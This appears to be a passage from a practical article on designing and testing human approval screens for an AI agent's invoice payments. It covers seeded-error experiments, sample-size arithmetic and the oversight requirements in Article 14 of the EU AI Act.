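No list of questions covers every fault, so the screen could begin by showing the invoice and asking, "What, if anything, needs explaining before we pay this?" A reviewer might then notice that the cartridges don't fit any of the company's printers. We don't yet know whether such a question helps, or whether it works better first or last.

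Each specific question also needs a "cannot tell" option. Without one, a reviewer who can't read the handwriting has to guess, and the software will treat the guess as a reading of the note. The screen can include a follow-up question about whether the document is missing, illegible or contradictory. Reviewers can also easily use "cannot tell" to avoid work, so the company should track how often each reviewer chooses it and for which questions.

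### Turning answers into a decision

Before reviews begin, the company should decide what will happen after each answer. For payments, a mismatch or a "Cannot tell" on any question could hold the money until a second person rereads the relevant document. Anything entered in the open question would go to a senior accountant.

If reviewers misread 2% of the answers and their mistakes are independent, this rule will hold about 8% of sound payments on a form with four questions (1 − 0.98⁴). At 200 payments a week, about 16 would each need one document read again, which seems reasonable when a mistake could send €9,000 to a fraudster.

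According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the simplest approval screens in current agent software offer only "allow" and "deny", while others also let the user edit the action before approving it. Here, an edit button would let the reviewer reduce the payment to €7,500, the price of 100 cartridges. The software should then check the edited payment as if it were new, since the reviewer can also make a typing mistake.

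Reviewers also need to be able to stop a payment even when every answer matches. A reviewer with good reason to distrust an invoice shouldn't have to enter a false answer to hold the payment.

### Testing the screen with seeded errors

The company can test the new screen by putting known faults into copies of real invoices and counting how many the reviewers flag. The software must block payment on these copies whatever the reviewer decides. Staff should know that the company runs such tests, but not which invoices it uses.

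The company could randomly assign reviewers to three groups. The first would get a plain approval prompt, the second would get the same prompt with a warning that some invoices contain errors, and the third would get the specific questions. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the questions do more than make reviewers more willing to object. All three groups need access to the same documents, including the delivery note, or the test will partly measure the value of having that note.

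It is better to assign a screen to each reviewer than to each invoice. Someone who answers questions about delivery notes on Monday may still check the notes when they see the plain prompt on Tuesday, which would hide the benefit of the questions.

The company should also decide at random whether each reviewer's seeded error comes early or late in a session. Every reviewer should see the same number of invoices, and the analysis should include anyone who stops early. Otherwise, fast workers could make up most of the late group.

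| Measure | How to calculate it | Possible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for covered errors | Share of seeded errors flagged when a question covers them | No higher than with the warning |
| Catch rate for uncovered errors | Share of seeded errors flagged when no question covers them | Lower than with the plain prompt, so the questions may be narrowing attention |
| False rejection rate | Share of sound invoices flagged | Rises so much that d′ does not improve |
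| Time | Median time per invoice, plus any second reading | Staff fall behind and start to hurry |
| Decline over a session | Catch rate for early errors minus the rate for late ones | As large as with the plain prompt |

Someone who has not seen the screen's questions should write some of the seeded errors. Otherwise, the test will mostly contain errors that the designers thought of, and the new screen will look better than it is. Someone also has to check the invoices that reviewers flag but that were assumed to be correct, because a few will contain real errors that nobody knew about.

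Seeding many errors gives more data but makes faults more common than in ordinary work, which may keep reviewers unusually alert. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were forbidden, so reviewers could catch a much smaller share of errors in an office where 1 invoice in 200 is faulty. Showing many reviewers one seeded error each gives a more realistic measurement than showing a few reviewers dozens.

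### How many reviewers the test needs

Suppose the company expects reviewers with the plain prompt to catch 13.6% of seeded errors, as Anthropic's testers did, and wants to know whether the questions raise this to 25%. If each reviewer sees one seeded error, the number needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.136 and *p*₂ = 0.25, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.305/0.013, or about 184 reviewers per group. The required group size depends heavily on how much improvement the company hopes to detect.

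| Catch rate with the plain prompt | Catch rate with questions | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 20% | About 530 |
| 13.6% | 25% | About 184 |
| 13.6% | 40% | About 40 |

These numbers are for only one comparison. If the questions cover only half of the seeded errors, the company needs 368 reviewers per group to have the same power for both covered and uncovered errors. To detect a decline from 17% to 5% within a group, it needs about 103 reviewers who see the error early and another 103 who see it late.

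False rejections are easier to measure because each reviewer sees many sound invoices. Telling a rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,140 independent decisions per group. If 184 reviewers each judge 40 sound invoices, the group will make 7,360 decisions, but one person's decisions tend to resemble one another. To allow for this, statisticians divide the total by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *ρ* at 0.05, the 7,360 decisions are worth about 2,500 independent ones, which is still plenty.

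Most companies don't have hundreds of reviewers, and showing a few people more seeded errors helps only up to a point. If *ρ* is 0.1, a group of ten reviewers can't provide more information than 100 independent decisions, however many errors they see. That is too few to distinguish 13.6% from 25%. But if each reviewer sees six errors, the group's 60 decisions provide as much information as 40 independent ones, which is enough to detect an increase from 13.6% to 40%.

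A small company could instead have every reviewer use both screens, in random order. Comparing each reviewer's results on the two screens removes much of the variation between reviewers, though habits from the first screen may affect how they use the second. If that is also impractical, the company can still look for a very large improvement, but the lack of a clear difference wouldn't prove that the screens are equally good.

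### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must know about automation bias and be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

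The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

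SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists education, employment, critical infrastructure and border control among the areas covered by the December 2027 date. An AI that grades students' exams could therefore be high-risk, but an agent that pays for toner probably isn't.

Article 14 does not require specific questions or approval prompts, or set a minimum catch rate. A screen with a "reject" button lets a person override the AI, even if reviewers almost never notice when they should. A seeded-error test would give a provider much better evidence than the button does that people can oversee the system effectively.

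### When an endorsement prompt is enough

Some payments don't justify the time that specific questions take. If the questions add two minutes to each review and the reviewer costs €30 an hour, they cost €1 per payment. If 1 payment in 200 is faulty and the questions raise the catch rate by 50 percentage points, they catch one more fault in every 400 payments, at a cost of €400. Unless an average fault costs more than that, a plain approval prompt is better, and having no prompt may be better still. False rejections would raise the cost further. By the same calculation, a plain prompt is also better for actions that the company can easily undo.

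An endorsement prompt also suits judgments of taste. If the agent drafts a note thanking the supplier for a quick delivery, the main question is whether the manager is happy to send it, and there is no source to check that against. Separate questions about warmth, length and formality could make the decision harder. Similarly, the physicians agreed less about relevance when they rated an answer sentence by sentence. The note may still contain a fact worth checking, such as the delivery date.

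A company may also want a named person to authorise a €9,000 payment, so that someone is accountable for it. In that case, the screen can end with an "authorise" button.
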